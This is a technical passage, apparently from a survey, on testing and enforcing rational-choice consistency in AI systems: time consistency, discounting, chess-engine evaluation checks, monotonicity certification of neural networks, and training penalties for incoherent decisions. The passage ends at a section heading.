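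Many people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because the ratio of the two probabilities is the same in both pairs. If an agent with these preferences has a 25 per cent chance of being offered the second choice, it plans in advance to gamble, but takes the sure money if it gets the offer.

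An agent that maximises expected utility can't plan to take an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000 if it would prefer the sure money on reaching the choice. If receiving nothing has a utility of zero, preferring the sure money means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by the 0.25 probability of reaching the choice gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the agent also prefers the plan to take the sure money. This step follows the independence axiom, because both plans include the same 75 per cent chance of receiving nothing.

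The reversal can cost money. Suppose the agent initially plans to take the sure $3,000, and a trader charges it a dollar to switch to the gamble. If the agent reaches the choice, the trader charges it another dollar to switch back. Compared with refusing both trades, the agent loses two dollars if it reaches the choice and one dollar if it doesn't, so it is worse off however the chance event turns out.

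Violating independence implies dynamic inconsistency only if the agent judges a plan by the overall probability of each outcome and, once it reaches a node, ignores the branches that didn't happen. An agent could violate independence and still carry out its plan if it still counted the 75 per cent risk it had just survived when making the choice. So failing a test of independence on ordinary lotteries doesn't show that a system is dynamically inconsistent.

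### Agents that foresee their own reversals

A naive agent expects to follow its present plan, while a sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and plans around that. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent values the $110 at $15.28 and the $100 at $14.29. If it is naive, it would pay nothing for a contract that binds it to wait, because it already expects to wait. If it is sophisticated, it predicts that it would take the $100 without the contract, so it would pay up to 99 cents for it. Without a contract, both agents take the $100 on day 30.

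This affects how a tester should phrase the question. If asked "What will you do on day 30?", a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it will take the $100. Its stated plan then matches its later choice, even though its preferences have reversed. Asking "Which would you like to end up with?" would reveal the reversal, and offering a binding contract would also show whether the agent foresees it.

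Observers who assume consistency can draw the wrong conclusions about such agents. Someone who sees only that the agent took $100 on day 30, and assumes geometric discounting, will infer that δ is below 0.909. That would make $100 in 30 days worth less than $5.73 to the agent, when the agent in fact values it at $14.29. If the agent had earlier paid 50 cents to lose the option of taking the $100, the observer would struggle to explain the payment, because a consistent agent gains nothing by removing an option when no other agents are involved. The observer might even conclude that the agent dislikes being offered $100.

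An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting and sophistication can explain both actions. But behaviour alone doesn't establish these assumptions, just as it didn't establish the preferences of Armstrong and Mindermann's imagined driver. The contract also serves the agent of day 0 at the expense of the agent of day 30, and a formula that fits both doesn't show which preference counts as what the agent really wants.

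### An axiom for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect rewards, and its standard model discounts them geometrically, multiplying each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether rationality requires this. His agent ranks prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. His axiom of dynamic consistency is

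(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and Π and Ω are two policies the agent could follow after a. T(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The agent must prefer "do a, then follow Π" to "do a, then follow Ω" if and only if it prefers Π to Ω once it has committed to a.

The hyperbolic agent breaks this rule around day 25, when one more day of waiting changes its ranking of the two payments. The common-ratio agent doesn't break it, because Pitis requires preferences to agree before and after an action, but not before and after the agent learns which state it has reached. He couldn't reasonably require agreement in every state, since a policy that is better on average may be worse in some states, such as when it rains. His separate independence axiom rules out the common-ratio reversal.

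Geometric discounting with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but other kinds of discounting can too. Pitis proves that the axioms require utility to take the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh gave for memoryless preferences, a reward for the first step plus the utility of the rest multiplied by a positive discount. The discount may depend on the state and the action, and it may exceed 1 for some steps, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever beside a cliff on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. He gives the low path a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and assigns further values to routes that change level. These utilities satisfy the axioms, but no fixed γ fits them all. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the mixed routes would give the low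 path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

Pitis also shows that an agent's optimal behaviour may not reveal its discount factor. For any γ in [0, 1), there is a set of rewards under which the same policy is optimal and has the same utility. An observer who doesn't know the agent's rewards could therefore explain its optimal behaviour with any γ in that range. The explanations differ on plans the agent would not choose, so a tester has to ask about those too.

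All of this assumes that preferences are memoryless. Pitis notes that including enough of the history in the state always makes this assumption hold. For a language model, the natural state is the whole prompt.

### Three ways to ask a language model

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the passage of time can affect its answers only through the prompt. "Would you like $100 today or $110 tomorrow?" is the same text on day 0 as on day 30, and the same model gives each answer with the same probability on both days. Time invariance therefore holds if the prompt contains no date or history. A model used this way that violates stationarity must also violate time consistency. The argument fails if the system adds a record of earlier conversations to the prompt, or if the developer replaces the model between the two days.

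| Design | What the tester does | What it tests | What can confound it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-date questions | Asks about today or tomorrow, and in a separate prompt about 30 or 31 days from now | Stationarity | Assumptions about interest rates or the risk of not getting paid |
| Plan, then choice | Asks for a plan, then says in the same conversation that day 30 has come | Dynamic consistency | The model can copy its earlier answer |
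| Fresh session | Asks for a plan in one conversation and for the later choice in another | Dynamic consistency | The two prompts differ in wording and in the history they give |

A tester can easily ask thousands of two-date questions. But a model may answer by calculating an interest rate, in which case its answers reflect its training text more than its patience. It may also treat a promise of money in 31 days as less reliable than money in hand.

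In a single conversation, the plan is part of the prompt for the later choice. A model that has just written "I would wait for the $110" may write it again because people in its training text rarely contradict themselves so soon. The tester can check this by inserting the opposite plan as if the model had written it. If the model then carries out the inserted plan, it is following the text, and a match between its plan and its later choice is weak evidence of dynamic consistency. Repeating a question can also lead the model to change its answer, because the user may seem to be hinting that the first one was wrong. To measure this effect, the tester should include conversations in which the question is repeated without any time having passed.

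The mood of a conversation may also affect a model's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* gives an example in which the small model Qwen3-4B was indifferent between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, but took the $100 when told to act as a frightened human. If a conversation turns tense between the plan and the choice, a reversal might be due more to the tone than to the date.

A fresh session removes the earlier answer, but it can also remove relevant history. If the later prompt mentions only "$3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000", it omits the 75 per cent risk of getting nothing that the model has just survived. That risk may legitimately affect the model's choice, much as earlier winnings may affect whether someone gambles. The fairest test describes the entire decision tree in both prompts and changes only the sentence that gives the model's current position. Even then, the later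 position is hypothetical, and the model's answer may not match what it would choose if it had actually reached that point.

### Money now or money later

The largest recent experiment on language models and delay is in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which asked 16 models released between 2024 and 2025 to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It tried 240 combinations of sum and delay, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. For each delay, it estimated the annual interest rate that best fitted the model's choices. The experiment used none of the designs described above.

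| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Geometric discounting would give the same rate at every delay, and GPT-5 comes close to this. In nine of the 16 models, however, the one-month rate was the highest of the four, a pattern that hyperbolic discounting would produce. Fish and colleagues suggest that it could also come from a fixed cost of waiting. They quote one of 20 trials in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused $105 in a month partly because of the "mental load" of being owed money.

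A fixed cost of waiting would explain much of Gemini's impatience. If Gemini discounted at 8.8 per cent a year and also required $1.35 for any wait, the four fitted rates would be 24.8, 11.4, 10.1 and 9.0 per cent, which is fairly close to the actual ones. But the data can't show whether the $1.35 would apply to each of two future payments, because every question in the experiment included an immediate payment. If the $1.35 applied to both, the two charges would cancel while both payments were in the future. On the day the earlier payment came due, only the later one would carry a charge, so a small premium could produce a reversal.

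The experiment therefore doesn't test dynamic consistency. It gives indirect evidence about stationarity, because unequal rates imply a violation only if the model's utility is linear in money and nothing but the amount and the delay affects its choices. The results are otherwise quite solid. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models that took this version applied it correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so they can do the arithmetic. Adding any of 36 names for the user hardly affected the default rates of the six models tested.

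*Sparks of Rationality* studies both risk and delay. It tests completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly, and finds that models comply with them more often when they reason before answering. The independence test is relevant to the common-ratio reversal, but because it uses lotteries rather than plans, it shows only whether a model has preferences that could lead to a reversal.

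For delay, the researchers fitted

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)))

where d is the time between the two payments and r is the premium for waiting. Qwen3-4B's fitted curve sloped the wrong way, so that it needed a smaller premium to accept a longer delay. The larger Qwen3-8B needed a bigger premium, as one would expect, though it discounted short delays only weakly. The formula includes the gap between the payments but not how far off the earlier one is. It therefore assumes stationarity and can't test it. If the earlier date varied in the data, adding it to the formula as a third variable would provide a test.

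A wrong slope does not necessarily reflect strange preferences. In the printed example about $105 tomorrow, the 4B model reasoned at length about whether $100 could earn more than $5 in interest overnight before answering that it was indifferent. No ordinary investment pays 5 per cent a day, so the model seems to have made a mistake about interest. Anyone who fitted a discount rate to such answers would record that mistake as impatience.

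Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of a later version of the same small model. One of their methods was activation patching, in which they ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. The components with the largest effects were in layers 21, 24, 31 and 35. The model's internal activity first represents the horizon on a scale from seconds to centuries, then becomes a signal for one option or the other where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

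Patching shows which parts of the network produce a choice, but neither it nor the behavioural results show whether the choice would be the same at a later node. The language models' hyperbolic discount rates (k) were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At rates that low, a reversal could occur only within a narrow range of premiums, so a test would need finely spaced amounts.

The prompts in a second behavioural test specified when the outcome would matter. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. In those cases, the 4B model chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time, mostly because of the position of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The test checks whether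 a model chooses means that suit its ends. If a model can't do that reliably, its later choices will often differ from its plans for reasons unrelated to its preferences. A test of dynamic consistency would need conversations with several turns, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave to future work.

### A chess engine before and after its own move

Of these experiments, the closest to a test of dynamic consistency uses a chess program. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to find mistakes in systems that play too well for people to judge their moves, so they looked for sets of answers that can't all be right.

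Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and plays far better than any human. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, assuming best play by both sides. Fluri and colleagues had Leela score 400,000 positions from master-level games and recommend a move in each, then played that move and had Leela score the new position. Leela scores from the point of view of the player to move, so the second score should be the negative of the first. If Leela rates White's position at 0.4 and White plays the recommended move, Leela should rate Black's position at −0.4.

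A small drift is normal, because each move brings the end of the game nearer and removes some uncertainty. Fluri and colleagues estimate the expected drift at roughly 1/N, where N is the number of moves left, counting each player's moves separately. With 40 moves left, that is 0.025. They don't count such small differences as failures. Differences above 0.05 may still include some ordinary drift, but those above 0.25 are much harder to explain that way. At the standard setting, where Leela examines 400 positions in its search, differences above 0.25 occurred in 0.2 per cent of cases, or about 800 of the 400,000.

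| Positions searched | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now force checkmate.

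The computation had changed between the two positions. With the rook already on e8, the search started one move further along and found the checkmate. A change in preferences would be an odd explanation, since developers built Leela to win and that goal was the same before and after the move. Leela had not lost any information either, because the whole board was visible throughout. The table supports the computational explanation, because the large differences became much rarer as the search got longer. The decline was slow, however. With eight times as much search as the standard setting, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

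The check also compares scores, whereas dynamic consistency concerns rankings. If the scores of all the available moves fell by the same amount, the recommended move would still be the best. Chess engines can also report the sequence of moves they expect, which makes a stricter test possible. A tester could play the first move and the expected reply, then see whether the engine still chooses the move it had planned next.

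Three other checks help show where the drift comes from. When a player had only one legal move, Leela's scores before and after the move differed by more than 0.25 in 0.05 per cent of cases. Swapping the two players' positions gave differences that large in 0.01 per cent of cases, and rotating or reflecting a board without pawns, which doesn't change the game, gave them in 0.6 per cent. So Leela sometimes scores equivalent boards very differently, and the same weakness could cause some of the differences after a recommended move. These checks used different kinds of positions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

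Random sampling can also miss the worst cases. For the rotated boards, the researchers generated positions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies those that produce the largest differences. With a search of 1,600 positions, the algorithm raised the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.01 per cent to between 0.08 and 0.2 per cent.

A second engine, Stockfish, gave a similar picture. Its modern version scores positions with a neural network, and its older version uses rules that human experts wrote. After the recommended move, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 5.1 per cent of cases for the neural version and 1.6 per cent for the older one, although the researchers had matched the two for playing strength. The older version needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength. With equal search, its rate rose to 4.4 per cent and it played much worse than the neural version.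 Consistency therefore seems to depend more on the amount of search than on the quality of the scoring, and a weaker player isn't necessarily less consistent. (Stockfish reports certain wins and losses more readily than Leela, which inflates its differences, so one can't compare the two engines directly.)

Fluri and colleagues ran related checks on language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The models gave probabilities for future events, and four forecasts should satisfy

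P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

GPT-4 missed by more than 0.04 on 58.8 per cent of sets, and GPT-3.5 on 68.6 per cent. This matters for plans because P(A given B) is the probability a forecaster should assign to A after learning B. If a model plans for a rail strike using one probability of delays, then uses another when the strike begins, it may drop its plan even though its preferences have not changed.

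The other forecasting checks were easier. GPT-4 failed badly on 10.9 per cent of questions paired with their negations, on 12.5 per cent of paraphrases, and on 16 per cent of questions about quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the men's 100-metre record. Telling it to consider each question together with its negation cut the negation failure rate to 2.9 per cent, but the paraphrase failure rate rose to 17.3 per cent, so improving results on one check doesn't necessarily improve them on another.

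The paper's legal experiments test dominance and sensitivity to wording, not consistency over time. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A separate model that judged human rights cases was stable when the researchers reworded a random fact, but half of its findings of no violation flipped when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily.

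### Information, forgetting and error

The chess engine is easy to interpret because its goal is known and it has full information about the game. A language model that acts over many steps is harder to interpret. Suppose it plans a trip by the toll road but takes the ring road at the junction. It may have read a traffic report, lost the plan because the prompt had grown too long, or miscalculated, or its ranking of the roads may have changed. A study that only counts how often plans and choices differ cannot distinguish these four causes.

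Random error alone can often make a model's plan differ from its choice. If a model picks the toll road 80 per cent of the time at both nodes, and its answers are independent, its plan and its choice will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of trials even though its preferences have not changed. The tester should therefore compare the rates at the two nodes rather than individual pairs of answers. The tester needs about 80 answers at each node to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

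Miscalculation that favours one side is harder to remove, because it doesn't average out. To look for it, the tester can ask the model how long each road will take from here and what it will cost, as well as which one it chooses. If the model's estimates change between the nodes but the traffic doesn't, the reversal probably came from those estimates. The tester can also give the model more time to reason. With Leela, more search made the differences rarer, and a reversal that disappears when a language model reasons for longer looks more like an error than a change of preference. A reversal that persists could still be an error the model makes every time.

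To test whether a model changed course because it forgot the plan, the tester can run the later choice twice, once with the plan and its reasons restated and once without. If the model follows the plan only when it is restated, it may have forgotten the plan, or it may be copying the restatement. Restating only the facts, without the decision, helps to distinguish these explanations.

To test how a model responds to new information, the tester first asks what it would prefer if a traffic report announced a ten-minute delay, and later supplies that report. A model that planned to switch in that case, and does switch, is dynamically consistent. The test covers only the reports the tester thought of, so some reversals will always remain unexplained in a real task with open-ended events.

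Stating a plan can also influence the later choice. Fluri and colleagues mention this limit of their method, which asks for predictions in parallel and so can't deal with predictions that affect their own outcome. A plan in the prompt is such a prediction. Testers could measure how much difference stating the plan makes by asking for the plan in one copy of the conversation and the choice in another, with everything else the same.

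It would also help to know that a test can detect a change of preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offer a possible way to create one. They added a fixed set of numbers to the activity in one layer of their model, which multiplied the odds that it favoured the long-term option by about 3.4. A tester could ask for the model's plan without this intervention and its later choice with it, then check that the test detects a reversal. The method is still crude. Stronger interventions degraded the model's writing, and the same layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so the intervention might disturb the model's reasoning as well as its time preference.

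## Guarantees from weights, architecture and training

The tests described so far examine a system's answers to questions. They can reveal a violation, but they can't rule one out when a network accepts more inputs than anyone could try. For more assurance, a developer can prove the condition from the network's weights, choose an architecture that can't violate it, or train the network to satisfy it. The first two methods give guarantees but only work for some kinds of network, while training can be used on almost any network but doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

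### Proving dominance from the weights

Consider a network that scores options described by numbers, where more of each attribute is better. The score is monotonic if raising an attribute never lowers it, whatever the other attributes are. A better option then never scores below a worse one. (Dominance also forbids ties, so strictly it requires the score to rise.)

Sampling can easily miss a failure. Take the function

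f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

which combines two threshold units of the kind that made the route planner's exchange rate change at 45 minutes. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and f rises from 0 to 1. Above 1, both are active, so each further unit of x adds one point and subtracts two, and f is back to 0 at x = 2. A tester who tries a thousand values between 0 and 1 will find nothing wrong.

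Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, turn the search for such a fault into an optimisation problem. The slope of f depends only on which units are active. Let z₁ and z₂ equal 1 when the first and second units are active and 0 when they aren't, so that the slope is z₁ − 2z₂. The problem is to make this slope as small as possible. For x between 0 and 3, these constraints tie z₁ and z₂ to x:

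x ≤ 3z₁, x − 1 ≤ 2z₂ and x − 1 ≥ −(1 − z₂)

The 3 and the 2 are the largest values that x and x − 1 can take, and −1 is the smallest value of x − 1. If z₂ = 0, the second constraint keeps x at or below 1. If z₂ = 1, the third keeps it at or above 1.

| z₁ | z₂ | Possible x | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 only | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

The minimum is −1, so f isn't monotonic, and the solution shows where to find a counterexample: f(1) = 1, but f(2) = 0. A minimum of zero or more would have been a certificate that f never falls anywhere between 0 and 3. (At exactly x = 1, the constraints allow z₂ to be 0 or 1. If the range were 0 to 1, the method would report a slope of −1 at that single point, although f never falls within the range. Comparing f at two points would expose the false alarm.)

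The same method works for any two-layer network of this kind. If the score is Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ), its slope for attribute ℓ is Σ aᵢwᵢℓzᵢ, and each unit adds one variable zᵢ and its constraints. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such problems.

Liu and colleagues also show that a test that varies one attribute at a time can miss violations. They trained a small network on the records of people arrested in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The predicted risk should never fall when any of four counts of past offences rises. For one person, it rose with each count when the other three stayed fixed, but a record with fewer offences still had a higher predicted risk. Suppose, for example, that a person with one adult conviction and one juvenile felony scores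 5. Removing either offence might lower the score to 4, while removing both raises it to 6.

### How large a network can be

A network with n threshold units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers rule out many combinations at once, but solving time can still grow very quickly as n increases. Liu and colleagues certified two-layer networks with 100 units in the first layer in under four seconds on a 48-core computer, but considered an exact solution impractical with about 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver can also stop early and return a lower bound on the slope. A bound of zero or more is enough for a certificate.

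For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into two-layer blocks and checked each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network, but a monotonic network can also contain blocks that aren't monotonic, such as two that each reverse the sign of their input. They therefore trained every block to be monotonic. The networks in their main comparisons had between about 8,500 and 23,000 weights, not counting an image network that supplied features to one of them.

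Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking monotonicity has the same worst-case complexity as interval verification, which asks whether every input in a given region produces an output within stated limits. Robustness certification asks a question of this kind, such as whether small changes to an image can change its label. Wurm also shows that monotonicity checking and interval verification are both co-NP-complete for networks of threshold units, which other work had already established for monotonicity. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method is fast in every case. Wurm adds that existing interval checkers can decide monotonicity without modification.

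Such a checker can compare two copies of the same network. One copy receives x and the other receives x + d, where d is zero or more for every attribute that should raise the score and zero for the rest. The checker must prove that the first score never exceeds the second. For f, x = 1 and d = 1 is a counterexample.

The two problems have the same worst case but may take different amounts of time in practice. Robustness certification usually covers a small region, where many units can't switch between active and inactive. For example, if x is between 0.2 and 0.4, the first unit of f is always active and the second never is, so a solver has no combinations to search. Checking monotonicity over the whole range leaves many more units undecided. The size of network that robustness tools can handle is therefore a poor guide to the size that monotonicity checks can handle, and a complexity class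 doesn't imply any particular size limit. Solvers have probably improved since 2020, but a language model with 8 billion weights is over 300,000 times as large as the largest network in Liu and colleagues' main comparisons. The language model also has no numerical input for minutes or dollars, so a solver can't bound the slope of its output with respect to either.

Wurm's general argument also applies to transitivity, because it covers any property that must hold for all inputs and needs only linear conditions on the outputs of such a network. For a network that compares two options, one could run three copies on A and B, B and C, and C and A, and search for options where every copy favours its first option. If the search proves that none exist, the network has no three-way cycle of strict preferences in the region searched. This is possible at least in principle for small pairwise networks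 whose options are lists of numbers.

A certificate applies only to the weights that the solver checked, so further training invalidates it. Faults in the computer's memory can also change weights. Wurm shows that checking a network against every possible fault within given limits is probably even harder than checking fixed weights, because the conditions then multiply unknown weights together and are no longer linear.

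### Designs that cannot violate a condition

Some designs make a proof unnecessary. If a network scores each option separately and a program picks the highest score, the choices are transitive for every possible set of options. Reward models work this way for a fixed prompt. A developer could do the same with a language model by asking it to rate each road out of 100 in a separate conversation, storing the ratings, and having ordinary code pick the highest. The ratings have to be stored because the model might rate the same road differently next time. The guarantee applies to the whole system, but the language model inside it could still produce cycles when asked to compare the roads in pairs. Similarly, a system that adds up fixed rewards with a constant discount factor per step has dynamically consistent plans.

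Dominance requires a further restriction on the weights. If no path from an attribute to the score has a negative product of weights, raising the attribute can't lower the score, because a threshold unit's output never falls when its input rises. This condition is quick to check, and f fails it because its paths have products of 1 and −2.

The rule also rejects some networks that are monotonic. The function 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) has a slope of 0 for negative x, 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 1 after that, so it never falls, but one of its paths is negative. Monotonic networks commonly have negative paths in practice. In one that Liu and colleagues trained, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative.

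The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to make every weight zero or positive, but then the slope can never fall as x rises, because raising x can activate units but not deactivate them. The tenth dollar therefore can't add less to the score than the first, which rules out the usual explanation of why people avoid risk. A designer can avoid this limit by pairing negative weights, as in −max(0, 1 − x), which rises until x = 1 and then stays level.

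Liu and colleagues compared their own method, which does not restrict individual weights, with networks with non-negative weights and deep lattice networks, both of which guarantee monotonicity by design. Their method is to train a network with a penalty on negative slopes, try to certify that it is monotonic, and train again with ten times the penalty if the proof fails.

| Task | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice network | Trained, then certified |
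|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (accuracy) | 67.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Chest disease (accuracy) | 64.7% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Comments on blog posts (error) | 0.168 | 0.161 | 0.158 |

Certification after training did best on all four tasks, but the differences are small. On the chest disease task, the gap between the first and last columns is no larger than the variation between training runs. The non-negative weights therefore reduce accuracy only a little here, though they might reduce it more where diminishing value matters.

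### What a fixed score leaves out

A network that gives each option a single score can't reproduce cyclic data. The choices of the family of three who share a car form a cycle, with each road beating the next on two thirds of trips. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three roads the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. A strict ranking predicts the usual winner in at most two of the three pairs, so it is right on at most 56 per cent of trips. A model that scores pairs could be right on 67 per cent.

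Whether this loss matters depends on where the cycle comes from. If the cycle comes from noise, ignoring it is an advantage. But each member of this family has a firm ranking, and equal scores make the members look indifferent.

Fixed scores also fail to describe choices when an option's value depends on the alternatives. Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the host offers a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. The first choice requires the small slice to score higher than the medium one, and the second requires the opposite.

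A network that sees the whole menu could learn her rule, but it could also change each slice's score from menu to menu, so transitivity would no longer be guaranteed. As a compromise, the score can depend on circumstances that all the options share, such as the time of day, but not on the list of options. The choices are then transitive within each set of circumstances. The designer still has to decide which circumstances to include, and this is the earlier problem of what counts as the same option.

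### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Training can reduce violations in networks whose design doesn't prevent them. Andrews proposes three training penalties that don't require people to supply correct answers. Each comes from a representation theorem, a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. Each penalty is zero when the network's answers satisfy the axioms and positive when they don't.

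The first penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. Someone bets against each at the model's odds, with the two sides together staking 50 cents on each bet. That person wins 30 cents on one bet and loses 20 cents on the other, whatever the weather. The guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar of total stake, and no other combination of bets guarantees more, so the penalty is 0.1.

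The second penalty is 1 − CCEI, where the CCEI is the efficiency index for budget choices. The fruit buyer's CCEI was 0.8, so its penalty would be 0.2.

The third tests beliefs and preferences together, using a 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito. Suppose a system buys two assets, each of which pays $1 per unit in one of two possible events:

| Day | Prices | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
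|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $3, $1 | 4, 3 | $15 | $13 |
| Tuesday | $2, $1 | 3, 4 | $10 | $11 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the system couldn't have afforded Monday's bundle on Tuesday. They still can't come from one set of beliefs and one risk-averse utility function. On Monday, the system bought more of the first asset than of the second, although the first cost three times as much. A risk-averse system values an extra dollar no more when it already has more, so it must assign the first event at least three times the probability of the second. On Tuesday, it bought less of the first asset than of the second, although the first cost only twice as much, so it must assign the first event at most twice the probability of the second.

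To measure the violation, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a number e and ignores the comparison if the result no longer exceeds the smaller payoff. Here the contradiction disappears at e = 0.75, because 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the penalty is 0.25. The CCEI penalty for the same purchases is zero.

Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on where the first has been inconsistent, and describing each problem in several ways so that wording effects count as violations. The paper reports no training run, so how well the penalties work is unknown. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, warn that a penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is sensitive to how the experimenter designs the budgets.

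### Training on consistent examples

Aguiar and Kashaev built consistency into the training data instead. They simulated 50,000 consumers who each spent 50 budgets on three goods, drawing each purchase at random and redrawing it if it violated GARP. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on 40,000 of the consumers and used the rest for validation. They tested the model on data from an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices. Given each person's first 35 choices, the model predicted the next ones from the prices.

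Fine-tuning reduced the average distance between predicted and actual purchases by 31 per cent, from 20.53 to 14.09, for the next choice. For predictions 5 to 15 choices ahead, the reduction was 17 to 18 per cent, though predictions ten choices ahead got worse for 33 people. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves, so the simulated consumers were useful even for predicting people who weren't fully consistent.

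The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from GARP. The simulated consumers also spent their whole budget every time, which the original model may not have predicted people would do. Fine-tuning another copy on consumers who chose at random but still spent the same budgets in full would separate the two effects. Aguiar and Kashaev don't report whether the model's own predictions satisfy GARP, so the result concerns the accuracy of those predictions, not their consistency.

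*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a more direct intervention, in which Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) so that its logit gap between two portfolios would match the gap implied by a chosen level of risk aversion, β. For example, if one portfolio has an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 50, and the other has a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the riskier portfolio's utility is 4.75 units higher at β = 0.0001 but 6.14 units lower at β = 0.0045. The training also penalised position bias, preference cycles, and changes in the odds when a worse third portfolio was added.

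| | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both estimates are close to their targets, but by Buchanan and Foster's own figures each is more than three standard errors away. This contradicts their statement that the targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

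Improving one kind of consistency could worsen another. An earlier model with the higher target, trained without most of the extra penalties, scored 0.999 on transitivity and 0.587 on independence. With those penalties added, independence rose to 0.800, but transitivity fell to 0.958. Five of the 120 test chains were now cyclic, even though one of the penalties was for cycles.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained models to act on their own beliefs. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Each case describes a situation in words, such as a student who may drop out. The model first estimates the probability p of the event. In a separate conversation, it learns the costs of each mistake, states the probability again and decides whether to act.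 Acting has the lower expected cost if

p ≥ cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, a model should offer support when its estimate of the dropout risk is 9.1 per cent or more. The training answers paired each model's original estimate with the action that followed from it. They never used the real outcome, so the training taught the models to be consistent but not to forecast better.

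Before fine-tuning, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Their probability estimates also changed when the costs appeared, although the costs did not affect how likely the event was. Fine-tuning reduced both problems.

### Coherence does not make the objective good

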